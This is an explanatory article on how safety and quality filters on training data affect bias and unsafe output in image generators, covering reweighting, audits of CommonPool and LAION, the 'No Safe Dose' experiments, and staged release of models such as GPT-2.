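The correction fails if the classifier is too good at this task. Suppose it learned exactly which pictures the filter removes. Of the 200 pictures of cats and dogs, 75 remain. Each remaining picture makes up 1/200 of the unfiltered dataset and 1/75 of the filtered one, so its weight is 75 ÷ 200 = 0.375, whether it shows a cat or a dog. Because the weights are equal, the reweighted dataset would still have twice as many cats as dogs.

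The classifier should therefore recognise broad categories, such as dogs or women, but not be able to tell whether the filter would remove a particular picture. OpenAI used a small CLIP model with a linear probe, which multiplies each of CLIP's numbers for an image by a fixed factor and adds up the results. But a classifier too weak to distinguish cats from dogs would give them all a weight of 1 and would not correct the bias.

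Choi and colleagues recommend testing whether the classifier is calibrated. If it gives each of a group of held-out images an 80% chance of coming from one dataset, about 80% of them should come from that dataset. They warn that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. In the cats and dogs example, a classifier that had learned the filter exactly would be perfectly calibrated and still useless. The developer therefore also needs a separate check, such as counting caption words again with the weights applied.

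OpenAI checked the reweighting by counting each caption word in proportion to its image's weight. The reduction for "woman" fell from 14% to 1%, and for "man" it went from 6% to –1%, a slight increase in frequency. A dataset evenly split before filtering would now have 49.5% women instead of 47.8%. The result is convincing because the weights came from images alone, while the check used the captions. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequency.

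These figures describe the weighted data, not the generated pictures. OpenAI reports only that, on prompts where it had seen bias, the filtered model's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's after fine-tuning with the weights. Choi and colleagues measured bias in generated pictures, using celebrity faces and an older type of generator. When they skewed one attribute, such as gender, their method reduced the bias by an average of 36.6% compared with the alternatives, though much of the bias remained.

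### What reweighting cannot do

Weighting only works on pictures that the filter has left in the dataset. If a filter removes every picture of breastfeeding, no weight will bring the subject back. Choi and colleagues assume that the biased dataset contains the same kinds of images as the one it should resemble, though in different proportions. If ten out of a thousand such pictures remain, their weights could be around 100, and the model would learn the subject from the same ten pictures repeatedly. In that case the developer needs new pictures or has to put back some that the filter removed by mistake.

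The weights can also undo the filter, because the weak classifier gives high weights to pictures that resemble those the filter removed, including explicit pictures the filter missed. In the invented pool of 100 million images, 1% were sexual before filtering and about 0.01% afterwards. If the classifier could recognise sexual images, it would give the 10,000 remaining ones a weight of about 95 each, and together they would count as 1% of the training data again. A developer can guard against this by inspecting the images with the highest weights and setting a maximum weight. OpenAI does not state in its account whether it did so, or how often the reweighted model drew explicit pictures.

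Finally, OpenAI's correction aims only to keep filtering from adding bias. The web data was already skewed, so the unfiltered model drew mostly male chief executives, and a perfectly corrected model would also do so. Choi and colleagues instead corrected toward a small reference dataset with the proportions they wanted. A developer could do this too, but would first have to decide on the right proportions and collect a dataset that has them.

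### Why DALL·E 3 had looser filters

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the system card, it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI says it "lowered the threshold" of the broad filters, evidently meaning that it made them less strict, since the change enlarged the training set. If the threshold is the score above which a filter removes an image, OpenAI raised it.

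The reason was that women made up a disproportionate share of the images that the sexual filter removed. OpenAI says that the looser filters reduced the model's bias against drawing women, and repeats its two explanations for the original skew. Unlike reweighting, loosening the filters restores a variety of removed images. It also reverses part of OpenAI's reasoning for DALL·E 2, when it accepted many false alarms because it could add images later.

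The system card gives no removal rates for the old or new filters, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the change made. In early trials, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female, so at least women were not missing. But the trial users chose what to ask for, and ChatGPT rewrote their requests, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the filters alone.

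With the looser filters, however, an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nude or sexual pictures, and harmless prompts sometimes led to suggestive ones, especially of women. OpenAI relied on checks on prompts and outputs to catch these. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but users of an open-weights model can remove such checks, so its developer has a stronger reason to keep the filter strict and correct the bias in other ways.

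### Quality filters skew the data too

Quality filters, which usually remove far more images than safety filters do, can also change who appears in the data. Hong and colleagues tested this with a CLIP filter on a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores and calculated each group's pass rate, the percentage of its pairs that remained.

To measure gender in the images, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of them and used the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, as the share of women fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already under-represented. Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter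 more often, but from the age of 20 men were more common and passed more often.

The filter also favoured Western languages and websites. English captions made up 35.5% of the total and 48% of them passed, so they would make up about 57% after filtering. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western languages had the next highest pass rates. Websites whose addresses end in a non-Western country code tended to have the lowest. This is partly because CLIP learned from English captions, but a smaller gap sometimes remained when the researchers looked only at English text.

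The pattern was different for race, with images that the researchers' method classified as Asian passing least often, followed by those classified as White, Latino and Black. Captions with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Earlier researchers had found a similar problem in text filters, although CLIP had not been trained to detect offensive content.

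None of this proves that a person's identity caused the filter to drop a picture. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that face-analysis software makes more mistakes on some groups than others. Whatever its cause, the difference matters to a developer who wants to know what is left in the training set.

The audit also showed how much an NSFW filter can miss. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind 400,000 pairs that had passed CommonPool's NSFW filter and found that 4,104 came from sites the internet company Cloudflare classed as NSFW. Cloudflare's category also includes violence and extremism. After CLIP filtering, 1,038 of those pairs remained. At these rates, the full 12.8 billion pairs would include about 130 million from such sites before CLIP filtering and 33 million after it.

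A picture from such a site may be harmless, so the researchers also read the captions. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, 11 of which had passed the CLIP filter. Five of the 211 contained words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to look at those images. They estimate that the full pool contains 6.3 to 7.2 million explicit captions, and that 250,000 to 450,000 remain after CLIP filtering. The Second range is too narrow for an estimate based on 11 captions. The researchers suggest removing everything from sites classed as NSFW, which is simple and does not depend on what the people in a picture look like.

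Filters for beauty can favour different groups from filters for nudity. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is and helped select data for Stable Diffusion. They took about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 and compared the captions of those above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to score above 6.5, while images whose captions mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Among the high-scoring images, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" and nine contained "transgender".

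An aesthetic filter might therefore bring the number of women back up after an NSFW filter had reduced it, but the women pictured would be different. If the NSFW filter mistakenly removes images of women in ordinary activities and the aesthetic filter selects for polished portraits, the count could look balanced while the pictures become more stereotyped.

Taylor and colleagues also used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. No image from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5. In a second collection, 693 of 14,112 portraits reached that score, but only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings and no abstract paintings did. The predictor learned mainly from scores given by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, which is a likely reason for these preferences.

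### Filters that try to keep everyone in

Text filters create a similar conflict between safety and representation. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods found in them. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data.

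One remedy is to filter less and then give more weight to the data that needs it. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both steps in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They trained models similar to CLIP on three English datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each. They filtered one dataset with CLIP and another with their own classifier, and drew the third at random. The CLIP-filtered data gave the best results on standard Western tests, but both filtered datasets did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from different parts of the world.

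In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues raised seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, from a combined 0.8% of the training data to 1% each. Results improved considerably for the rare languages and fell only slightly for common ones. But Maori had started at 0.001%, so each Maori pair had to count about 1,000 times as much, which leaves the model with very little variety to learn from. They also found that more data alone did not reduce gender bias. Models trained on 1 billion and 100 billion unfiltered pairs both matched about 85% of randomly chosen pictures to the label "male" rather than "female". They did not train image generators, so the size of these effects may differ in those models.

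A second remedy is to filter subgroups at different levels, which *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests as a way to preserve diversity. *SynthFaces* (2026), which describes a large set of artificial portraits, shows why this may be necessary. Its makers generated faces with balanced labels for attributes such as race and age, then removed pictures with visible flaws or the wrong labels. This improved quality but worsened the balance of ages, because the flawed pictures were not spread evenly across the groups. Faces in some rare groups also tended to look too similar, so the makers applied a similarity threshold specifically to those groups, while keeping the number of faces in each group nearly equal.

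This idea is harder to apply to a safety filter. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 pictures of women and 2% of 1,000 pictures of men are explicit. A perfect filter would leave 900 and 980, or 47.9% women. To remove the same percentage of both, the developer would have to leave 80 explicit pictures of women in the data or remove 80 harmless pictures of men. Equal removal rates are the wrong goal when the groups differ in how often their pictures are explicit. It makes more sense to equalise the rate of mistakes on harmless pictures and then use weights to correct the remaining imbalance.

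Separate thresholds could equalise those mistakes, but a higher threshold for women would also let through more explicit pictures of women. The developer would also have to label the perceived gender of every person in the pool, which raises its own objections. Retraining the classifier with the harmless pictures of women that it wrongly flagged is usually better, because it can reduce false alarms without letting more explicit pictures through.

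### Checking removal rates before and after filtering

A developer can find most of these problems before training by comparing removal rates across groups. A group's removal rate is the share of its pairs that a filter removed. Calculating it requires records of the removed pairs, so the filtering program should save each pair's caption, web address and filter scores before it discards the image.

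| Count by | How to do it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Count captions with words for gender, age, religion, sexuality and occupation | Including "black" and "white", which Hong and colleagues found mostly described clothes |
| Pairs of words | Count "woman" and "man" together with each occupation | Drawing conclusions from a handful of captions |
| People in the pictures | Label perceived gender, age and skin tone in a random sample | Treating the software's labels as facts |
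| Region | Use the caption's language, the site's country domain and the server's location | Assuming that a website's server is in the country it serves |

Developers should compare the pass rates of similar words with each other, not with the average. In CommonPool, 61% of the image-text pairs with "woman" or "women" in the caption passed the CLIP filter, about twice the overall rate. But English captions of all kinds passed unusually often, so this figure alone does not show that the filter favoured women. Pictures of women's faces passed less often than pictures of men's.

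The same software, with the same settings, should label people in the data before and after filtering, so that its mistakes affect both counts similarly. Being more selective about labels can also introduce a skew. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only the race labels their classifier was most confident about, the proportion of people labelled White went up.

The check then has four steps:

1. Calculate the removal rates for each filter separately and for all of them together, because two filters can cancel each other out in the total.
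2. Where one group loses many more pictures than a comparable one, have people look at a random sample of the removed pictures and record how many were harmless. Suspected CSAM must stay out of this step.
3. If most were harmless, retrain the classifier with those pictures or loosen the filter. If most were truly explicit, keep the filter and reweight what remains.
4. Repeat the counts with the new filter or the weights, and inspect the pictures with the highest weights.

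The sample has to be large enough to detect differences between groups. Hong and colleagues detected a difference of 3.8 percentage points between men and women with about 11,000 faces. A safety filter removes far fewer images, and to distinguish a removal rate of 5% from one of 6%, a developer needs roughly 10,000 pictures from each group. A random sample of the pool will contain too few pictures of rare groups. Counting words in captions takes little computation, so the developer can do it for the whole pool and then label people only in the pictures whose captions contain the relevant words.

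## Testing whether filtering changed the model

Comparing removal rates shows how a filter changed the data, but not how it changed the model. Comparing finished models from different companies doesn't isolate the filter's effect either. Friedrich and colleagues surveyed 17 released generators, but these differ in size, design and later training as well as in filtering, so nobody can tell which difference caused which result.

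The clean test is to train the same model twice, once on the full dataset and once on the filtered one, with the same settings, and give both models the same prompts. Any difference in the pictures comes from the filter or from chance, and repeating the training shows how much they differ by chance alone. Creţu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test removing images of children from the training data.

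### OpenAI's early tests with GLIDE

Comparing two GLIDE models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, revealed the "ceo" bias. OpenAI did not publish how often each model produced explicit images, so outsiders know that the filtered model produced fewer, but not how many fewer.

OpenAI trained another pair of models to test the removal of near-identical images, which earlier models had sometimes copied. The removal cut the dataset by almost a quarter, and the company worried that the model would get worse. Instead, people who compared pictures from the two models slightly preferred the one trained on less data. The removed images were largely redundant, so the result does not mean that a developer can remove any quarter of a dataset without making the model worse.

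Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, describe a much more drastic filter. They kept their main model private and released a smaller one, trained after removing images of people, violent objects and two hate symbols from the dataset. They then red-teamed the smaller model, deliberately looking for harmful outputs, and found no picture of a recognisable human. They had checked the people filter on a batch of only 1,024 images. They saw no people in the images it kept, which is compatible with about 0.3% of kept images showing someone. In a dataset of several hundred million, that could be hundreds of thousands of pictures. If that many remained, they were too few for this small model to learn to draw a person.

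Filtering images of people out of the training data did not remove stereotypes from the model. It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and the religious places it drew tended to look like churches. Nichol and colleagues also found that a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data could help their filtered generator produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, because filtering the generator's data did not change what CLIP had learned.

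The filtered model was also worse at some harmless tasks than a model of the same size trained on the team's main dataset. It had more trouble with unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, and drew poorer recycling symbols and orange triangles, though no filter had targeted either. The researchers suspected that the filtered model's dataset was too small. But the two models were trained on largely different collections of images, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filter.

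### Seven training sets

*No Safe Dose* is a much more thorough test. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator design on seven datasets that differed in size and in unsafe fraction, the share of images that a given classifier labels unsafe. They used LlavaGuard, which has nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images they had collected, or 1.2%.

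One model trained on the collection as it was, and another trained on the collection with every flagged image removed. Two more training sets included all the flagged images plus added copies of them, to reach unsafe fractions of 5% and 9.6%. The other three sets were smaller. All seven models trained for the same number of steps.

Each model then drew a picture for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 sought harmful pictures, 1,000 in each category. LlavaGuard judged the results:

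| Training images | Unsafe images, including copies | Unsafe fraction | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Filtering the original collection therefore lowered the rate by 4 percentage points. Three other classifiers, run on the same pictures, gave the fully filtered model rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. On all three, that model had the lowest rate, and the rate rose with the unsafe fraction.

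To see how much of the result was due to chance, Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and generated five sets of pictures from each trained model. Every filtered model's rate (11.4% to 20.1%) was lower than every unfiltered model's (20.6% to 22.9%). The exact spread is doubtful because the first row of each model's published grid is identical to the first column, probably through a copying error. Two later training runs of the filtered model agreed almost exactly, but a gap of 3 points between single runs of filtered models could still easily be chance.

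The study has other limits. Its seven image sets contained only AI-generated images, from FLUX and Midjourney models. The generators tested all had the same basic design, although tripling the size made little difference (16.3% instead of 16.6% for the filtered model). Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing power, so the company has a commercial interest in how people judge filtering. Outside researchers can check the results by applying for access to the team's models, pictures and safety labels.

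### The last unsafe images matter most

The rate of unsafe pictures rises quickly at first and then levels off. Friedrich and colleagues summarised this with a curve, where *p* is the unsafe fraction in per cent:

unsafe pictures (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 ÷ (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

With no unsafe images, the second term is zero and the rate is 16.6%. Half of the possible increase has happened by *p* = 1.2, and the rate stays below about 27% however large *p* becomes. The close fit is weak evidence for this exact formula, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and the seven datasets had only four different unsafe fractions. The levelling off is clear from the table alone.

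A filter with mediocre recall may therefore achieve very little on a badly contaminated pool. Halving the unsafe fraction from about 10% to 5% lowered the rate by less than 1 point, while going from 1.2% to zero lowered it by 4. Friedrich and colleagues later added a model with an unsafe fraction of 0.6%, which they tested on 4,000 of the prompts. Going from 1.2% to 0.6% had lowered the rate by 1.6 points, and going from 0.6% to zero lowered it by another 2.7.

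### Proportion or number?

A dataset with a higher unsafe fraction usually also contains more unsafe images. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 7.94 million and a set of 1 million. The model trained on the larger set produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, and the other did so 26.2% of the time, so the number of unsafe images could not explain the difference. When they instead kept the fraction at 1.2% and reduced the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100, the rate went from 20.6% to 21.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate was clearly higher with only 100,000 training images, perhaps because so small a set has too little variety.

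A developer whose image pool doubles can therefore keep using a filter with the same recall, even though it will miss twice as many unsafe images. This reasoning does not apply to CSAM, because every copy is illegal.

Repetition of the training images complicates the result. Every model processed 25.6 million images (100,000 steps of 256 images), so models trained on the set of 7.94 million went through it about three times, and those trained on the set of 1 million about 26 times. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the proportion of unsafe images matters only because it determines how often a model is trained on one. They trained the 0.6% model for twice as long, so that it processed about as many unsafe images as the 1.2% model had. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model. This suggests that the proportion itself matters, but a gap of 1.2 points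 between single runs on 4,000 prompts is weak evidence.

### Why harmless prompts stay near 1%

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of each model's pictures were classified as unsafe, with no relation to the unsafe fraction. Friedrich and colleagues attribute these to classifier errors. Filtering made a difference only on the harmful prompts, where the rate was 18.3% for the 0% model, 22.8% for the 1.2% model and 28.2% for the 5% model.

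They conclude that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from such prompts. That figure compares the filtered model with the 5% model, whose data they had deliberately made worse. Compared with the model trained on the original collection, filtering removed about a fifth of the risk.

OpenAI's second reason for filtering was that an unfiltered model might return explicit pictures to people who had not asked for them. The result for harmless prompts is reassuring but does not rule this out. With 1,000 prompts, the test could easily miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%, which would mean 5,000 more explicit pictures a day on a service that makes a million. The captions in the study were also either generated by other models or were the prompts used to make the images. On the web, an explicit picture may have an innocent caption, and a model could learn to connect the two.

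The rates also count only one picture per prompt, though a user can run the same prompt again. When Friedrich and colleagues used the filtered model to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 15.6% of the pictures were unsafe, but about 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture.

### What remains when every flagged image is gone

A rate of 16.6% from a dataset with no flagged images needs an explanation. LlavaGuard may have missed unsafe images, the artificial training pictures may have had some peculiarity, or the text encoder may have been responsible. Friedrich and colleagues trained further models to test each possibility:

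| Training data, with no flagged images | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|
| 6.69 million images that all four classifiers passed | 13.6% |
| 769,000 images that all four classifiers passed | 13.8% |
| 769,000 images that LlavaGuard passed | 15.3% |
| 7.85 million images that LlavaGuard passed | 16.6% |
| The same 7.85 million, with the SafeCLIP text encoder | 9.6% |
| 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard passed | 23.1% |

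Requiring all four classifiers to approve every image removed another 14.7% of the data, mostly because LlamaGuard-3 flags far more images than the others. The rate of unsafe output fell to 13.6%, which is within the range of chance variation for the ordinary filtered model. The stricter filter may therefore not have helped, and most of the unsafe output remained either way.

The result with real photographs was worse, at 23.1%. This is higher than any result from the ordinary filtered model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is unclear because the photographs, which came from MONET, were also fewer than the artificial pictures and had different subjects and captions. But most developers train on real photographs, so the study's main figures may understate how much a filter leaves behind for them.

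The safer text encoder, SafeCLIP, made the largest difference. It is a modified CLIP, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary CLIP, whose rate of 14.7% it reduced by about a third. Filtering lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so the effects of the two measures add together. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data had a lower rate (13.0%) than the original encoder with filtered data (16.6%).

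### Why the researchers changed their explanation

In the later version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues point to the generator's own ability to compose unsafe pictures from harmless parts as the source of the remaining risk. In the first version, from May 2026, they wrote that this risk was "rooted in the text encoder's own pretraining". That was a natural reading, because the encoder had learned from unfiltered web text and replacing it had lowered the rate.

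They changed their minds mainly because of an attempt to remove the unsafe meaning from the encoder's output. They averaged the numbers the encoder produced for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the averages as the "unsafe direction". They then removed the part of each encoded prompt that lay along that direction before the generator used it. If the encoder's representation of unsafe content was causing the problem, the rate should have fallen, but it was 15.6% before and 16.8% after. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%. New tests with four classifiers and real photographs also made missed images and artificial data less likely explanations.

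This change of interpretation is reasonable, but the test rules out only the simplest version of the earlier explanation. An encoder could spread unsafe meaning over many directions, and SafeCLIP's lower rate still needs an explanation.

Classifier mistakes could also explain part of the 16.6%. After 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps, two runs of the fully filtered model had rates of 33.5% and 28.8%. Both fell to 15.6% by the end, although neither run's training data contained any flagged images. Half-trained models draw distorted bodies, which a classifier may mistake for injuries or nudity. If finished models still draw some, part of the 16.6% is badly drawn images rather than harmful ones. Having people check a few hundred of the flagged images would help settle this.

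### Which content responds to filtering

The effect differs greatly between the nine categories. The table shows six of them, each as a share of all the pictures a model generated.

| Category | Share of the flagged training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
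| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Filtering the original collection cut nudity by 40%, sexual content by 25%, and violence by only about 10%. Weapons and drugs made up the largest share of flagged images, but removing them had less effect than removing nudity, so a developer should not set priorities by counting flagged images alone.

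Hate and self-harm did not fall. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that these categories depend more on context than on any particular visual content, since a picture can humiliate someone without showing anything unusual.

A simpler possible reason is that the filter had almost nothing to remove, since only 0.2% of the flagged images, around 200 pictures, showed self-harm. Both categories did rise at 9.6%, where the researchers had added equal numbers of copies from every category. Filtering might therefore help more in a collection with a lot of hateful imagery than it did in this one.

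### Does filtering cost quality?

Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering had no measurable cost in quality. They had each model draw pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions and used three automatic measures:

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) turns pictures into lists of numbers that describe their content, then compares the average and spread for generated pictures with those for real photographs. Lower is better.
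- CLIPScore measures how well each picture fits its caption, according to CLIP. Higher is better.
- ImageReward is a model trained on people's choices between generated pictures. It predicts how much people would like a new one, and higher is better.

| Training set | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% unsafe, 7.85 million images | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% unsafe, 7.94 million images | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
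| 9.6% unsafe, 8.64 million images | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |
| 1.2% unsafe, 100,000 images | 26.5 | 0.256 | −1.209 |

The filtered model had the worst FID and ImageReward of the seven, but by margins too small to mean much. The model in the last row was trained after nearly 99% of the images were removed, and a separate measure suggested that its pictures were much less varied, yet its FID was better than that of the full-sized models. Measures that hardly change after such a large removal are unlikely to detect the removal of 1.2%.

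CLIP-based scores can also mislead. Nichol and colleagues compared two ways of steering GLIDE towards a prompt, and people found that the method with the lower CLIP scores produced pictures closer to the captions.

None of the three measures tracks who is in the pictures. If a filter caused a model to draw every chief executive as a man, each portrait could still be sharp, fit its caption and please the viewer. All three could therefore miss the "ceo" problem in OpenAI's filtered model. To find this kind of damage, a developer has to count people, for example by generating a few hundred pictures for each of several occupations with both models and comparing the perceived gender, age and skin tone of the people shown.

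The result also applies only to a light filter. OpenAI removed about 5% of its images for DALL·E 2, while Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% for their main comparison. Their quality comparison does not include the model trained after all four classifiers had removed a further 14.7%.

### Did filtering spoil the bodies in Stable Diffusion 3?

Many users of open models believe that filtering reduces image quality. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, and users soon posted many of its pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies on forums. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that some of them blamed censorship of the training data. They thought a model had to be trained on images of naked bodies to learn anatomy.

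404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes Stability AI's research paper as saying that the company used detectors to remove explicit content before training. Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, a site where people share custom models, blamed safety measures for the bad anatomy in the model's images and had made a similar complaint about an earlier model, SDXL. Civitai allows pornography and argues that adult training data improves models, so he was not a neutral source. The reporter wrote that he did not know whether Maier's theory was true, and Stability AI did not answer his questions.

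Stability AI later said in its *License Update* that the main problems involved body poses and words "too rarely seen in the training set". The company did not name the safety filter as the cause. A strict filter could make certain poses rare, for instance by removing images of people who are lying down or wearing little, but the poses could also have been rare from the start, or a quality filter could have removed them.

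Other parts of the training could also have been at fault. According to the model's page on Hugging Face, Stability AI first trained it on 1 billion images, some of them synthetic, then fine-tuned it on 30 million attractive ones and 3 million images that reflected people's preferences. The model also had a new design, which Stability AI said it was still learning to use. No published test compares two versions of the model that differ only in the filter, so the complaint remains unproven. In October, Stability AI announced a replacement in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* and admitted that the June release had not fully met its standards.

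The evidence is somewhat better for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose much stricter filter had removed many harmless pictures of people. After loosening the filter and training further, Stability AI reported that version 2.1 had "improved anatomy and hands". That fits the users' theory, but the extra training alone could have caused the improvement. A fair test would have given a copy of version 2.0 the same extra training with the old filter, then had people count the anatomical errors in both models' images.

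Even a clear result would not show which missing pictures mattered. The filter removed nudes, but it also wrongly removed pictures of clothed people, and a model might learn anatomy well from dancers, swimmers and athletes. In that case the developer would need a more precise filter and would have no reason to put pornography back. The results of Friedrich and colleagues don't help here, because none of their quality measures is specific to bodies.

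### Later training can undo part of the benefit

Developers usually fine-tune a model on a small set of attractive pictures after its main training and before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues did the same with all seven of their models. They used about 3,100 images from a collection called Alchemist, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe.

Every model became less safe after fine-tuning. The fully filtered model's share of unsafe pictures rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the other models' shares rose by 4.0 to 9.6 points. Filtering still helped, since the 9.6% model ended at 32.2%, but the gap between that model and the fully filtered one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The fully filtered model was now less safe than the unfiltered model had been before fine-tuning.

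The fine-tuning was extreme, because each model went through the same few thousand pictures about 1,600 times. But repeating the test with a twentieth of the steps also raised the filtered model's rate by 8.7 points. In the same test, the rate for a model with the SafeCLIP encoder rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, though that model was still safer than the filtered one. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes a model better at drawing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones. If so, choosing the fine-tuning images more carefully would not prevent the rise.

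Making a model faster can have a similar effect. Developers often train a copy of a finished model to produce a picture in about four steps instead of several dozen. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested two pairs, each an original model and its faster copy, on 1,000 prompts that sought nudity. The share of pictures in which a detector found explicit nudity rose from 24.3% to 32.3% in one pair and from 25.6% to 32.8% in the other. The two faster copies were trained with different methods, so the rise is not limited to one method.

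A developer therefore has to repeat the test after each later stage of training and on every version it plans to release. Retesting a finished model requires only new pictures and a classifier. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model to compare takes more computing time, but less if the models are small. Friedrich and colleagues' 21 original training runs averaged about 120 GPU-hours each, or roughly 15 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. With runs that short, a developer can train several filtered and unfiltered copies of a small model before choosing the filter for a large one.

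## Planning a staged release: who gets access, to what, and when to go on

A fixed set of prompts reveals only the faults that its designers thought of, so a developer also needs other people to try the model. Giving them access in stages makes sense because a developer can easily widen access later but often cannot narrow it again.

### What each group can find

A release can have as many as seven stages, though few developers use them all.

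1. Staff can test unfinished versions and turn the safeguards off. They can also run ready-made prompts before any outsider has access. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, counted 119,561 prompts in eight public collections. Nearly half come from one collection about sexual exposure, so a good overall score could hide poor results on other subjects.
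2. Hired red-teamers look for ways past the safeguards and bring knowledge that staff may lack, such as which symbols extremists use in another country. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes bringing in experts while the model was still in development, then turning the risks they found into repeatable tests.
3. Trusted testers, such as illustrators, use the model for real work. They discover which harmless requests the safeguards block, which red-teamers have little reason to check.
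4. People from a waiting list have no relationship with the company. They misunderstand instructions and try things that nobody planned for, and a few have bad intentions.
5. Opening the model to all users brings out very rare faults, and misuse that takes many people, such as a craze for fake pictures of one celebrity.
6. A programming interface (API) lets other companies build the model into their own products. The developer learns how the model behaves when someone else's software writes the prompts and sends thousands of them automatically.
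7. Downloadable weights let researchers study the model with no safeguards in the way, and let anyone alter it. The developer hears about faults and misuse only if somebody reports them.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. GPT-2 had four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In February, OpenAI published the smallest version and withheld the rest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May.

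| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI released larger versions of the model in stages, and anyone could download each version as soon as it came out. Developers of image generators usually give more and more people access to a single model instead. Staging by size lets a developer learn about a stronger model from a weaker one, but only about the faults they share.

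Four research institutions studied the full version while OpenAI was still withholding it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full version. However, a developer who compares each stage only with the one before can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. In this case, the last two increases totaled 0.84 points.

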